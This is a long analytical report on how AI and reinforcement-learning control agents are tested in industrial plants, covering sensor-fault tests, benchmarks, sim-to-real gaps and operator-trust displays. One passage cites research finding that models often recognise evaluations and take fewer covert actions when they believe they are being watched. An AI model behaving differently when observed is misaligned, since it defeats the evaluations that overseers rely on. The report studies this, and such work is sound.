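The DCVerse case study doesn't mention a failed sensor, pump or chiller, but a test at RISE, a Swedish research institute, included a failing sensor. According to Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, AI agents monitored a timber-drying kiln in a simulated sawmill and could diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. A humidity sensor then gradually began to give false readings. None of the AI models identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the false readings led to damaged wood in the simulation.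 The magazine doesn't name the models or say how many runs there were, how fast the sensor drifted or which other measurements the agents could read.

Drift is hard to spot when a control loop relies on the drifting sensor. Suppose a controller holds the humidity in a timber kiln at 60 per cent, but its sensor drifts upward by one percentage point an hour. The controller keeps venting moist air to bring the reading back to 60. After 15 hours the sensor still reads 60, but the true humidity is 45 per cent, and the timber may crack because its surface is drying faster than its core.

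The recorded humidity in this example stays exactly on target, so an agent could find the fault only from other signals, such as vents open unusually wide for that stage of drying or timber losing moisture ahead of schedule. RISE's simulated kiln may have worked differently, but the same difficulty arises wherever a controller acts on a faulty reading.

RISE is developing ways to add more context to industrial data, including what each sensor measures, where it sits, its unit and which values are reasonable. A temperature of 50 degrees, for example, can be normal in a kiln but a sign of serious trouble in a cooling system. This context should prevent some crude mistakes, but it wouldn't reveal the drift in the example, because 60 per cent is a reasonable humidity for a kiln. The agent would also have to know which measurements normally change together.

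Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the magazine that an agent is only as good as the information its tools provide and only as dangerous as the actions they allow. The tools, rather than the models, may therefore have caused the failure. Even an excellent model might have been unable to detect the drift if it could read only the faulty sensor. The failure is much stronger evidence of a weakness in the models if the agents could also read the vent positions and the weight of the timber.

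The test was part of OTTO, a project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT systems. Vinnova funds the project, and its page *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* lists a budget of 11.82 million kronor and an end date of April 2029, so more detailed results may follow.

Even a crude simulation can expose a weakness worth fixing. The RISE agents missed a false reading, which is a problem whether or not the simulated timber cracked at the right hour. The DCVerse saving depends much more on the simulator's accuracy, because a moderate error in the chiller model could remove most of the saving. If the RISE agents had caught the drift, that success would have been narrow, because an agent that notices a drift of one point an hour may still miss a drift of half a point an hour or a sensor that freezes.

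### Designing a fault test

Fault injection means deliberately introducing faults to see how a system responds. A good test runs the simulated kiln twice with the same timber, weather and random noise, but introduces the fault in only one run. Any consistent difference in the agent's behaviour is then due to the fault. The engineers repeat this with different drift speeds and starting times, and record whether the agent noticed the fault, how long it took and how much timber it saved. Language models can answer differently each time, so the engineers need to run each pair several times.

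The fault-free runs are needed to measure false alarms, because an agent that raised an alarm every hour would catch every drift. Suppose an agent detects 90 per cent of faulty sensors but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of normal batches. A test with only faulty batches would show only the 90 per cent detection rate. If one batch in 100 has a faulty sensor, 1,000 batches produce 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Only about one alarm in 12 is real, so operators would probably start ignoring them.

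The number of runs matters even when the agent misses the fault in every run. After five misses in five independent runs, its true detection rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 30 misses in 30 runs, the upper limit is about 10 per cent, by the rule of three. Without the number of runs, the RISE result shows that the agents can miss this fault, but not how often.

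A conventional detector is a useful comparison. One standard choice is the cumulative sum, which adds up small discrepancies until they become too large to be noise:

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+e_t-k),\qquad \text{alarm when } S_t>h$$

Here $e_t$ is the sensor's reading minus an estimate of the humidity from other instruments. The allowance $k$ stops ordinary noise from accumulating, and $h$ is the alarm threshold. In the kiln example, $e_t$ is 1 after the first hour, 2 after the second and so on. With $k=1$, $h=10$ and hourly readings, the sum goes 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, so the alarm comes in the sixth hour, when the true humidity is still 54 per cent.

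Real data would be noisier, and somebody would have to supply the independent estimate. But if these few lines of code find a drift that an agent misses with the same data, the agent's tools gave it enough information and the weakness lies in the agent. If the code misses the drift too, adding an instrument to the kiln may help more than improving the model.

Fixing the weakness can also spoil the test. If developers add "check the humidity sensor for drift" to an agent's instructions, the agent might then pass every time. It would be better at finding this fault, but the score would no longer indicate how well it finds faults it hasn't been warned about. To measure that, testers need to keep a set of faults hidden from the developers.

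The agent might also realise that it is in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they believe they are being evaluated. A simulated plant may contain many clues, such as unnaturally clean data or a fault within the first hour. A language-model agent that recognised them might look for faults more carefully than it would on an uneventful night shift, or it might take more risks because no real timber was at stake. Neither study involved industrial control, and no published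 experiment seems to compare how the same language-model agent behaves in a simulated plant and a real one.

### Benchmarks with no plant behind them

Shared benchmarks let different teams test their agents on the same simulated process. The best known in process control is probably the Tennessee Eastman problem, which Downs and Vogel of Eastman Chemical published in 1993. It simulates a reactor and its separation equipment, with 41 measurements and 12 variables that a controller can adjust. The company based it on a real process but changed the chemicals, reaction rates and operating conditions to protect its secrets, so no one can check an agent's score against a matching real plant.

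The benchmark includes some protective limits, such as shutting the process down if the reactor pressure exceeds 3,000 kilopascals. An agent that repeatedly trips this limit needs more work, but the simulation doesn't cover what operators would have to deal with after the shutdown.

Downs and Vogel included 20 disturbances and described 15 of them: changes in the feeds and cooling water, a slow drift in the reaction rates, and two sticking valves. None of the 15 is a drifting sensor, so an agent could handle them all and still miss the fault in RISE's kiln. Researchers can add sensor faults themselves, but then their scores can't be compared with older ones.

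PC-Gym, which Bloor, Torraca and colleagues released in 2024, is a newer, open-source collection of simulated processes, including a stirred reactor, an extraction column and a crystalliser. Users can add disturbances and constraints, and compare agents with a model predictive controller that uses the simulator's exact equations. The performance of this controller, called an "oracle", is an estimate of the best achievable. If an agent scores far below it, the agent or its training must be the cause, because both controllers run on the same simulated process.

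The same comparison would mean less on a real distillation tower, where no controller has the exact equations. An MPC that easily beat an agent in the benchmark might lose to it on the real tower if the MPC had a poor model and the agent had trained on many versions of the tower. The reverse is also possible, because MPC replans from live measurements, while the agent may have learned to rely on the simulator's details.

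Developers can partly address this by testing an agent in a different simulator from the one that trained it. For example, they might train it on a clean heat exchanger, then test it with 20 per cent less heat transfer and an extra minute of valve delay. If its score falls sharply, it is too fragile for a real tower, where both changes could easily happen. A good score shows only that the agent can handle the two changes the developers chose. Tests on real equipment, such as the later runs of the German heating-network agent, automatically include the other differences between the simulator and the equipment.

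### The furnace and the factory layout

Ahmed, Azzalin and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Manufacturing*, describe a reinforcement-learning agent that sets the power of the induction coils in a forging furnace in Karlskoga. The most valuable results may come from the conditions that the furnace's digital twin simulates worst. In normal production, operators have little trouble keeping the steel at the right temperature. They follow recipes for each diameter and type of steel and adjust the power slightly from experience.

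Their difficulties come in holding mode, when the bars roll back and forth. The steel cools in the gaps of about 25 centimetres between the coils, so a bar can develop hot and cold stripes. If the stripes become too severe, the operators may have to unload the bars, let them cool and start again. An agent that handled this mode well could save a lot of steel, energy and time.

However, the twin that Ma and colleagues tested predicted temperature less well in holding mode than in normal production. Its errors were larger in the second zone than in the first, and Ahmed and colleagues describe the second zone as the most intensely heated. The twin also left out heat conduction, which helps even out hot and cold patches. If the agent trained in this twin or a similar one, the stripes in its training may have formed and faded differently from real ones.

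Ahmed and colleagues say their results demonstrate "the potential for significant waste reduction" in a real industrial setting. A simulation can support a claim about potential, but to show an actual reduction, the forge would have to count scrapped bars with and without the agent, over periods with similar numbers of stoppages, because much of the scrap comes from restarts and holding.

Companies also use simulation to plan whole factories. In January 2026, Siemens and PepsiCo announced that they were building digital twins of some of PepsiCo's US factories and warehouses, in which AI agents could try out changes to machines, conveyors and pallet routes. The companies said that this approach could identify up to 90 per cent of potential problems before anyone altered the real site, and that an initial deployment had raised throughput by 20 per cent. They do not seem to have published a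 study design behind either figure.

Checking the 90 per cent figure would require knowing how many problems the twin missed, and these become visible only after construction. If the twin found 90 problems and 10 more appeared in the first month, the figure would be right. If another 30 appeared over the following year, it would fall to 69 per cent. The 20 per cent rise in throughput is a claim about a real site, so it could be stronger evidence, but only with a comparison that separates the twin's effect from new equipment, changes in demand and other improvements made at the same time. Even then, it would be evidence about moving goods through a building. A twin that accurately predicts queues of pallets may not model the temperatures, pressures and levels that a control agent has to manage.

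## Experiments that ran the same controller in simulation and in reality

Very few developers have run an agent in its simulator and then on the industrial plant it represents. A team at the Technical University of Darmstadt did this with the heating-network agent. The agent beat the existing controller on cost and supply temperature in simulation, but did worse on both in the real network.

The figures come from *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*. Tobias Lademann is the first author of both that paper and the benchmarking study that included the trial, so the developers measured their own agent. But this is publicly funded university work, and the result is easier to believe because it goes against their agent.

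### The heating network and its model

The network supplies hot water to the ETA Research Factory, which the university uses as a test site. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler makes heat only. The factory uses the electricity or sells it to the grid. The agent can charge or discharge one storage tank, the active storage. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the equipment that makes heat and the equipment that uses it, and nothing controls it directly. The water at the top of the buffer should reach 70°C when the factory is in production and 55°C when it only needs to heat the building. The weather barely affects this network, unlike the factory's two other thermal networks, so the team could repeat an experiment under similar conditions.

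The agent sends its choices to the industrial computer that runs the network, where they overwrite those of a rule-based controller. Local control loops continue to run the pumps and valves. An action mask, described earlier, keeps each heat and power unit running for at least three hours. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer leaves the range from 45 to 85°C during production, the rule-based controller takes over until the temperature has recovered. This fallback does little for the quality of the heat supply, because the agent stays in control even if the middle of the buffer cools to 46°C and the top is well below 70°C.

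The team wrote the simulator in Modelica, a language for describing physical systems by their equations, and calibrated it on data from the real network. Its error over a two-day validation period was 6 per cent for accumulated electrical energy and 5 per cent for accumulated gas. *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues) reported errors of −13.3 and −11.6 per cent for an earlier model of the same network over 24 hours, so the calibration seems to have improved. The longer period may account for some of the improvement, because an overestimate on one day can cancel an underestimate on the next in an accumulated total.

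Several calibrated parameters also finished at the edge of the range the search allowed. If a search can set a heat-loss coefficient anywhere between 1 and 5 and settles on 5, a wider range would probably have led to a higher value. The parameter is then likely to be compensating for something else, such as missing physics or a faulty meter, which is also the paper's own interpretation of its results.

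Errors of 5 or 6 per cent sound small beside the saving of 18 per cent that the simulator went on to predict. But the operating cost is a difference between two larger sums, because the electricity offsets part of the gas bill. Suppose that the model predicts 20 for gas and 12 for electricity, which gives a net cost of 8. If the real units use 5 per cent more gas and make 6 per cent less electricity, the net cost is

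$$20\times1.05-12\times0.94=9.72$$

which is over 21 per cent higher. If they use 5 per cent more gas and make 6 per cent *more* electricity, the net cost is 8.28, less than 4 per cent higher. The paper gives the errors without their signs, so either case is possible. It gives no calibration error at all for the water temperature, which is where the agent later did worst.

### The results

The team ran both controllers for 90 simulated days and for three days each on the real network:

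| Measure | Rules, simulated | Agent, simulated | Rules, real | Agent, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Mean runtime of heat and power units (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
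| Total reward | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

The agent was 18 per cent cheaper than the rules in simulation but almost 4 per cent more expensive in reality. Its water was slightly closer to the target temperature than the rules' water in simulation, but more than three times as far below the target in reality. The ranking of the two controllers also reversed on efficiency and total reward. The agent still emitted less CO₂ than the rules on the real network, but its advantage shrank from 9 per cent to just over 1 per cent.

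The agent did better on runtimes in reality than in simulation. Short runs wear the units out, and in simulation the agent's runs were less than a third as long as the rule-based controller's. In reality they were almost equal. (The paper's text lists wear among the measures on which the agent did less well in reality than in simulation, but by its figures the agent did better.) This result is based on very few runs, because one of the two units stayed off throughout and, with a mean run of 10.8 hours, the other can have had at most six runs in three days.

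### A model that was right about the old controller

The rule-based controller's results help separate faults in the simulator from ordinary differences between the periods. Its temperature shortfall was 1.1 K in both simulation and reality, so the simulator seems to have represented the network well under its usual controller. The agent's shortfall rose from 0.9 K in simulation to 3.5 K in reality.

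The same pattern appears in cost, which fell by 0.5 ct/kWh between simulation and reality for the rule-based controller but rose by 1.4 ct/kWh for the agent. Anything that affected both controllers equally, such as the level of demand in those three days, should have moved both costs in the same direction. The 1.9 ct/kWh difference between the two changes is specific to the agent and exceeds its entire simulated advantage of 1.6 ct/kWh.

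The most likely explanation is that the simulator was less accurate for the agent's way of running the network. When Lademann and colleagues validated the earlier model, they ran the conventional strategy in both the simulator and the plant. The agent instead leaves the active storage permanently switched on and frequently switches it between charging and discharging, which can turn a negligible error into a serious one. Suppose that the simulator omits a 30-second delay each time the storage changes direction. The tank would then differ from the simulation for two minutes a day under a controller that changes direction four times a day, but for 48 minutes under one that does so every 15 minutes. Real equipment is likely to have delays that the simulator omits, because manufacturers often don't disclose their local control logic in detail.

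The agent also relies heavily on a tank without an accurate measure of how much hot water it holds. Hot water floats on cooler water, and each tank has only three temperature sensors. If the top sensor reads 80°C and the middle one 50°C, the boundary between hot and cool water could be anywhere between the two sensors. The sensors are a third of the tank's height apart, so the agent's estimate of the amount of hot water could be off by up to a third of the tank. The paper identifies this uncertainty as a problem for deployment but doesn't test how much of the shortfall it caused.

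Both of the agent's strange habits, the constant switching and the idle heat and power unit, were already visible in simulation. The simulator was therefore a good guide to what the agent would do and a poor guide to what would happen as a result. An engineer who watched the simulated run could have seen the switching and asked whether the model was accurate for it. (Unfamiliar behaviour may also put operators off, as the paper points out.)

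The developers attribute this behaviour to missing forecasts, the reward weights and the discount factor. These are faults in how they set up the problem, so a perfect simulator would have produced the same behaviour. The agent did not respond to price changes in simulation either, so its simulated saving didn't come from the flexibility that the storage was meant to provide. The temperature shortfall, however, appeared only on the real network.

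In 2025, Schäfer, Krau and colleagues trained agents in simulation and on a real helicopter testbed to examine the effect of how the learning problem is set up. The Darmstadt paper cites their work for the point that reward weights, episode lengths and starting states can strongly affect what an agent learns. A developer who sees an agent fail on real equipment may blame the simulator when the reward was at fault. Running the agent in both places helps to distinguish these causes, because a badly set reward usually harms performance in both.

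### What three days can show

In simulation, both controllers started from the same state. On the real network they started with different amounts of heat in the tanks, which matters more in a short trial. A cubic metre of water holds about 1.16 kWh of heat per degree, so a controller whose five-cubic-metre tank starts 20 degrees warmer has an extra 116 kWh. With an average demand of 50 kW (an invented figure, like the size of the tank), that is about 3 per cent of the heat needed over three days, but only 0.1 per cent over 90 days. The agent's cost in the real trial was less than 4 per cent above the rule-based controller's, so the starting conditions could explain most of that gap. The team divided its results by the energy supplied or by time to make the trials comparable, but this doesn't remove an advantage in stored heat.

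The temperature result is harder to dismiss. If the shortfall is a plain average over time, the agent's extra 2.4 K over 72 hours adds up to 173 degree-hours. A cold start alone could account for that only if the water stayed 20 degrees too cold for almost nine hours.

The table also compares 90 days in the simulator with three different days on the network. A cleaner test would replay those three days in the simulator with the measured starting temperatures and the same demand and prices. Any remaining difference would then come from the model or the sensors. Alternating the controllers every few days over several months would also help, because neither could then benefit from one lucky start.

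The paper doesn't report how often the rule-based fallback took over. The agent's real-world results include any periods when it did, so they may partly reflect the fallback's performance. If the fallback took over often, the agent alone would probably have done worse than the table shows.

Even with better measurements, the results would cover only one agent at one research site. The developers expect further technical, organisational and economic difficulties in factories that have to meet production targets.

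### Predictive control on real equipment

*Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) contains result files for three controllers from the same benchmark, each run in simulation and on the real network: the learned agent, a model predictive controller (MPC) and a market-based controller, in which pieces of software bid against each other in an auction. The paper on the agent gives no cost or temperature figures for the other two, so its table can't show whether MPC would have kept an advantage from simulation that the agent lost on the real network.

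The comparison matters because MPC replans at every step from measured temperatures. If MPC also did much worse on the real network than in simulation, the models or the sensors would probably be at fault. If it did about as well as in simulation, the agent's training would be the more likely cause, although an MPC controller's internal model can differ from the simulator used to train the agent.

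*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of both methods on the same heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana. Each method controlled the heat pump for a month by adjusting the thermostat. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, and after correction for the weather, model predictive control reduced the heat pump's energy use by 18.1 per cent and the reinforcement learning agent reduced it by 20.9 per cent.

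The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 30.9 per cent for MPC and 2.6 to 38.3 per cent for the agent, are too wide to show which saved more. The agent also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Heat loss is roughly proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. If it is 21°C inside and −5°C outside, keeping the house 0.7 degrees cooler reduces heat loss by about 2.7 per cent, which is nearly all of the agent's lead of 2.8 percentage points.

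These intervals also show why the Darmstadt team wanted a network that the weather barely affects. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of trial length, and a month gives roughly ±13 percentage points for MPC, three days in the same house would give about ±42. Halving the one-month uncertainty would take about four months per controller.

The agent in the house trial never trained in a simulator, so the trial doesn't measure a sim-to-real gap. The agent learned its first policy by imitating historical operation, then adapted in the house. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that in another house, installation would take four days for either controller, followed by two days of control work for the agent or five for MPC. But they had to abandon the first version of the agent as unworkable and modify it substantially. Without a simulator, some of the agent's mistakes affected the residents,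 and one of the complaints came during the early period of adaptation.

### Simulator-trained agents that did save energy

The Darmstadt result doesn't mean that simulator-trained agents always disappoint. Mulayim and colleagues list three earlier trials in homes or residential test buildings where an agent trained in a simulator and then controlled real heating or cooling:

| Trial | Simulator | Days | Reported saving | Compared with |
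|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knoxville, US, 2020 | Simplified heat-flow model | 5 | 11–21% of cost | Simulated baseline |
| Dübendorf, Switzerland, 2022 | Neural network | 5 | 27% of energy | Measured baseline |
| Dübendorf, 2025 | Neural network with built-in physical consistency | 30 | 26–32% of energy | Measured baseline |

The 2025 trial is the strongest of these. It lasted a month and used a measured baseline, with no reported loss of comfort. However, its agent controlled heating valves in one part of a building, which is simpler than coordinating two heat and power units, a boiler and a storage tank. We can see from the list that these agents worked, but it doesn't include simulated savings, so we can't tell how much of those savings was lost in reality. An agent that saved 40 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent in reality would still be worth installing, despite the large gap.

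The agent controlled a real house in Knoxville, but the reported saving depends partly on a model's estimate of what conventional control would have cost. If the true cost was 100 and the model estimated 110, an agent that cost 95 would have a reported saving of nearly 14 per cent but a true saving of 5 per cent.

Mulayim and colleagues count only 43 days of peer-reviewed residential tests before their own, including a fourth trial that used no simulator. Tests in commercial buildings are more common. In one comparison that Mulayim and colleagues cite, a form of predictive control saved over 50 per cent and a learned agent saved 48 per cent. When controllers failed in commercial buildings, the cause was often a communication error between computer systems rather than a fault in the control algorithm.

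### Late data

A simulator usually gives the agent every measurement at once, but in a factory some measurements arrive late. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (Hoss and Klarmann, 2026) studied this problem in dispatching, where software chooses which job a machine should do next. Despite the title, the test ran entirely in simulation and used no trained agent, so it tested the data problem on its own. Two simple rules chose jobs for a single simulated machine, one picking the job with the earliest deadline and the other the shortest job.

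In the simulation, a job can become blocked without the dispatcher knowing. The dispatcher has 0.85 time units between looking at the state of the factory and committing to a job. Hoss and Klarmann added a layer of software that keeps watching during this interval and cancels the decision if news arrives that makes it invalid. They ran each condition 50 times and measured how late the jobs were, with important jobs counting for more:

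| Delay before news arrives | Share of delays shorter than 0.85 | Lateness without the layer | Lateness with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 100% | 12.11 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 to 1.5 | 54% | 11.21 | 6.43 |
| 0.5 to 3.0 | 14% | 13.69 | 13.07 |

The second column follows from the first because Hoss and Klarmann drew the delays evenly from each range. The layer removed about 90 per cent of the lateness when information arrived in time and about 5 per cent when it mostly arrived too late. With medium delays, invalid decisions fell from about 62 to 49 per run, and the remaining 49 all depended on information that hadn't yet arrived. More checking could not have caught those, so the factory would need faster reporting to prevent them.

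The heating network changes slowly and its agent decides every three minutes, so a few seconds' delay probably matters little. The distillation tower's laboratory results are a bigger problem. If a purity result takes three hours and the agent moves a set-point every 15 minutes, it makes 12 decisions before it sees the effect of the first one on purity. An agent that received purity readings instantly in training has never had to deal with this delay. Developers can at least add the same three-hour delay to the simulator.

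### Causes that recur and remedies with a measured effect

In both Darmstadt and Indiana, the agent's commands passed through other controls before they affected the physical system. The heating-network agent picked operating modes, and local control loops decided how the pumps and valves would carry them out. The house agent chose an amount of electrical power, which software translated into a thermostat setting, and the power actually used depended on how the heat pump responded to that setting. A simulator can therefore model heat accurately and still be wrong about the effect of a command. Mulayim and colleagues name mismatches between the modelled and the true actions as one of the method's difficulties.

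Missing information is just as common. The Darmstadt agent had no forecasts and no exact measure of its stored heat, and the simulated dispatcher had no data on which jobs were blocked, so better physics wouldn't have solved either problem.

These studies don't measure how most of the remedies affect an agent in a real plant. The Darmstadt team roughly halved its model's energy errors between the two published versions, but the figures for those versions don't compare agents trained in each. The team also limited the agent to a few preset actions and added the mask and the fallback. The network ran stably with all of these in place, but no run left one of them out, so the trial doesn't show which of them the stability depended on.

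For a 2025 doctoral thesis, Heiko Ranzau developed methods for moving agents from the simulator to the real system at the same factory. The code and selected results are public in Ranzau's data set, *Anwendung von DRL zur Betriebsoptimierung industrieller Energieversorgungssysteme*. To isolate the value of such a method, a team would train two agents that differ only in whether they use it, then alternate them on the network over several periods.

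Hoss and Klarmann's layer has a clear measured effect, but only in simulation. For each decision, it also records separately what the software chose, whether the factory's computer systems accepted it, what the equipment did and whether a person intervened. With a similar log from the Darmstadt heating network, the team could have counted how often the fallback overrode the agent, and checked whether the water ran cold because the agent chose poorly or because the equipment failed to carry out a good choice.

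## Showing operators how the agent behaves

A demonstration can expose faults that summary figures miss, such as the Darmstadt agent's odd switching. It also affects how much operators later rely on the agent, so a demonstration that makes the agent look more reliable than it is can do harm.

### What different displays reveal

The simplest demonstration replays the tower's history and plots the agent's choices beside the operators' actions. It needs no simulator and uses real conditions, but the recorded tower can't respond to the agent. Suppose that the level rose to 58 per cent one night and the operator cut the feed to bring it back to 50. An agent that would have left the feed alone disagrees with the operator for four decisions. After that, its readings reflect the operator's correction, so its choices look sensible again. Over a day of 96 decisions, the replay shows 96 per cent agreement,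 yet the tower might have flooded with the agent in control. The first disagreement in each episode therefore matters more than the overall percentage.

A replay can also expose an agent trained in the wrong-sign model of the tower, which no test in that model can do. When the recorded tray temperature is two degrees too low, this agent recommends *closing* the steam valve, and any operator would object at once.

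Simulated what-if runs show where a series of the agent's own moves would lead, according to the model. Operators can test their own scenarios, such as a steam failure during a feed change. It helps to run the operators' recorded moves through the simulator first. If the simulated tower behaves differently from the one they remember, they know to put less trust in what the simulator predicts for the agent.

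Charts of typical actions reveal patterns that are hard to see in a single run. Soesanto (2024), in *Digital Twin and Smart Automation for Bitumen Extraction Process*, used them to examine an agent that chose set-points in a simulated oil-sands plant. Soesanto varied the level and density inside a large settling vessel, then used the physics of settling particles to check whether the agent's choices made sense. The analysis showed that the agent's choice of operating mode depended on the density of the waste stream as well as the grade of ore. Engineers can argue about a finding like that much more easily than about a neural network's weights. But the simulated plant was also based on settling physics, so the check probably shared some of its assumptions.

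Charts that show each action separately can mislead when the actions depend on one another. Suppose one agent controls the steam and another controls the feed. They raise only the steam 40 per cent of the time, only the feed 40 per cent and both together 20 per cent. Each agent raises its own variable 60 per cent of the time, so separate charts show "raise" as the typical action for both, even though the agents usually raise only one. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared separate charts like these with a summary designed to show coordination. The 20 participants answered questions about coordination better with the summary, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it.

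Injected faults show operators what the agent does when a gauge sticks or a pump stops, and what this looks like on their screens. Shadow mode tests the agent on new conditions that the developers couldn't have tuned it for, as well as any late readings and sensor failures that occur. The operator is still running the tower, so shadow mode, like a replay, can't show how the plant would respond to the agent's actions. Advisory mode adds a record of which recommendations people accept and why they reject the others. ENEOS's operators spent six months on this kind of review.

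### Showing the moments that matter

A tower running normally offers hours of uneventful footage, so developers have to choose what to show. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing the states in which the choice of action matters most. One of their definitions uses $Q(x,u)$, the agent's estimate of the long-term reward of action $u$ in state $x$. A state is critical if

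$$\max_u Q(x,u)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_u Q(x,u)>t$$

where $n$ is the number of possible actions and $t$ is a threshold. Suppose that five valve moves on a quiet afternoon have estimated values of 80, 80, 79, 79 and 78. The best is only 0.8 above the average, so the choice hardly matters. If the values near flooding are 75, 30, 20, 10 and 5, the best is 47 above the average and the display includes that state.

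The weakness is that the estimates come from the agent's own training. If the simulator leaves out flooding, all five moves look about equally good near the level limit. The display then omits the state the operators most need to see, and they would have to notice that it was missing.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that people aren't very good at judging a policy from its critical states. They recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to judge policies for the video game Pong. Five groups each saw a set of critical states, and four of the sets contained a planted error. A sixth group was told only that the policy wins 95 per cent of the time. People who saw the policy take a clearly wrong action said they trusted it much less. When a critical state was missing, people's stated trust barely changed, although they were slightly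 more inclined to take control. Even in the group that saw a faultless set, almost half would have taken control in a critical state much like one they had seen the policy handle correctly.

In a second experiment, 60 people from the same website judged two policies for driving on a simulated highway. The better one had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 time steps, while the worse one had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640. Their crash rates were similar, but the worse policy failed in some simple situations that the better one could handle.

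One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another saw a one-minute run, and the third saw randomly chosen states. Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They also reported more trust in the better policy, but that difference was not significant. Overall, they were less willing to take control from either policy than people who saw the other displays, so critical states made even the worse policy look more trustworthy.

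Showing operators critical states may also fail to distinguish two agents. HIGHLIGHTS, a widely used method from 2018, makes short videos of an agent's behaviour in important states. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability can produce similar videos if they behave alike in those states. It proposes instead showing where two policies disagree. For the tower, an obvious comparison is between the agent and the existing controller, because operators already know how the controller behaves.

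The best selection also depends on what viewers have to do afterwards. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, wanted to help people decide when to take over from an agent. They built a driving agent that drove well in three lanes of a highway but always accelerated or always braked in the leftmost lane. They scored possible summaries by training a second model on each one and measuring how well it predicted the agent's actions elsewhere. In a study of 160 people, those who saw a high-scoring summary of five episodes were better at choosing when to take over than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

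The study had no group without a summary, so it can't show how much a good summary helps. The fault was also cruder than most faults in a trained control agent would be. In an earlier pilot, people asked to recognise an agent from its summary paid so much attention to collisions that they neglected its speed and lane changes. Similarly, a dramatic flood in a demonstration of the tower could distract operators from noticing that an agent wears out a valve.

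Different viewers may also draw different conclusions from the same examples. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested two ways people might generalise from examples: expecting the agent to repeat what it did in a similar state, or inferring its goal and predicting what would serve it. They found that people use different approaches in different contexts, and that matching the examples to the approach can improve people's predictions. An operator who recalls what the agent did on a similar night and an engineer who assumes it is trying to cut steam costs may therefore need different examples.

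*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines HIGHLIGHTS with a breakdown of expected reward into its parts to help explain the agent's choices. On the tower, such a display might show that lowering the feed has an expected gain of 6 for level safety and loss of 2 for production. The operator could then see the trade-off, but both numbers would still be estimates the agent learned in training.

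*From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos by asking people to match each summary to an agent. This tests understanding better than asking whether a summary seems clear. However, one of the three agents acts at random and another is short-sighted, so they should be easier to tell apart than two well-trained versions of a tower agent.

### AI advice in a simulated control room

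A plant operator has to diagnose a process through instruments, whereas drivers and video-game players can rely on everyday experience. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Their 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them taking a master's degree in chemical engineering. All of them had written procedures on screen, and 25 also had AI advice.

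The advice came from a probabilistic model of the process, which looked for faults and compared actions over the next ten minutes. Reinforcement-learning agents then refined its suggestions. For one fault, the model recommended a nitrogen flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and an agent narrowed this to 5.6. The system ignored any agent's value that fell outside the model's range. The panel could display the cause of a predicted failure before any alarm sounded, according to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024).

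Participants with the advice reacted much faster to the two simpler faults:

| Fault | Mean reaction time without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure controller fails | 276 s | 107 s |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 s | 63 s |
| Cooling fault with a flood of alarms | 190 s | 117 s (difference not significant) |

The AI group also seemed to understand less of what was happening. When Mietkiewicz and colleagues interrupted participants to ask about the plant's current state and what would happen next, the AI group scored lower. Participants' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly between the groups. If this holds for working operators, asking them whether they still feel aware of what the plant is doing won't detect the problem.

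Mietkiewicz and colleagues plausibly suggest that over-reliance may explain the lower scores, but they didn't test this directly. The system corrected its own early mistakes and then recommended sound actions, so nobody had to reject advice that stayed wrong. They also write in the abstract that the system reduced cognitive workload, although the overall workload index did not differ significantly between the groups. Frustration was lower, and so was heart rate, at borderline significance. The team had built the system it tested, and two members worked for Hugin Expert, which sells software for this type of probabilistic model.

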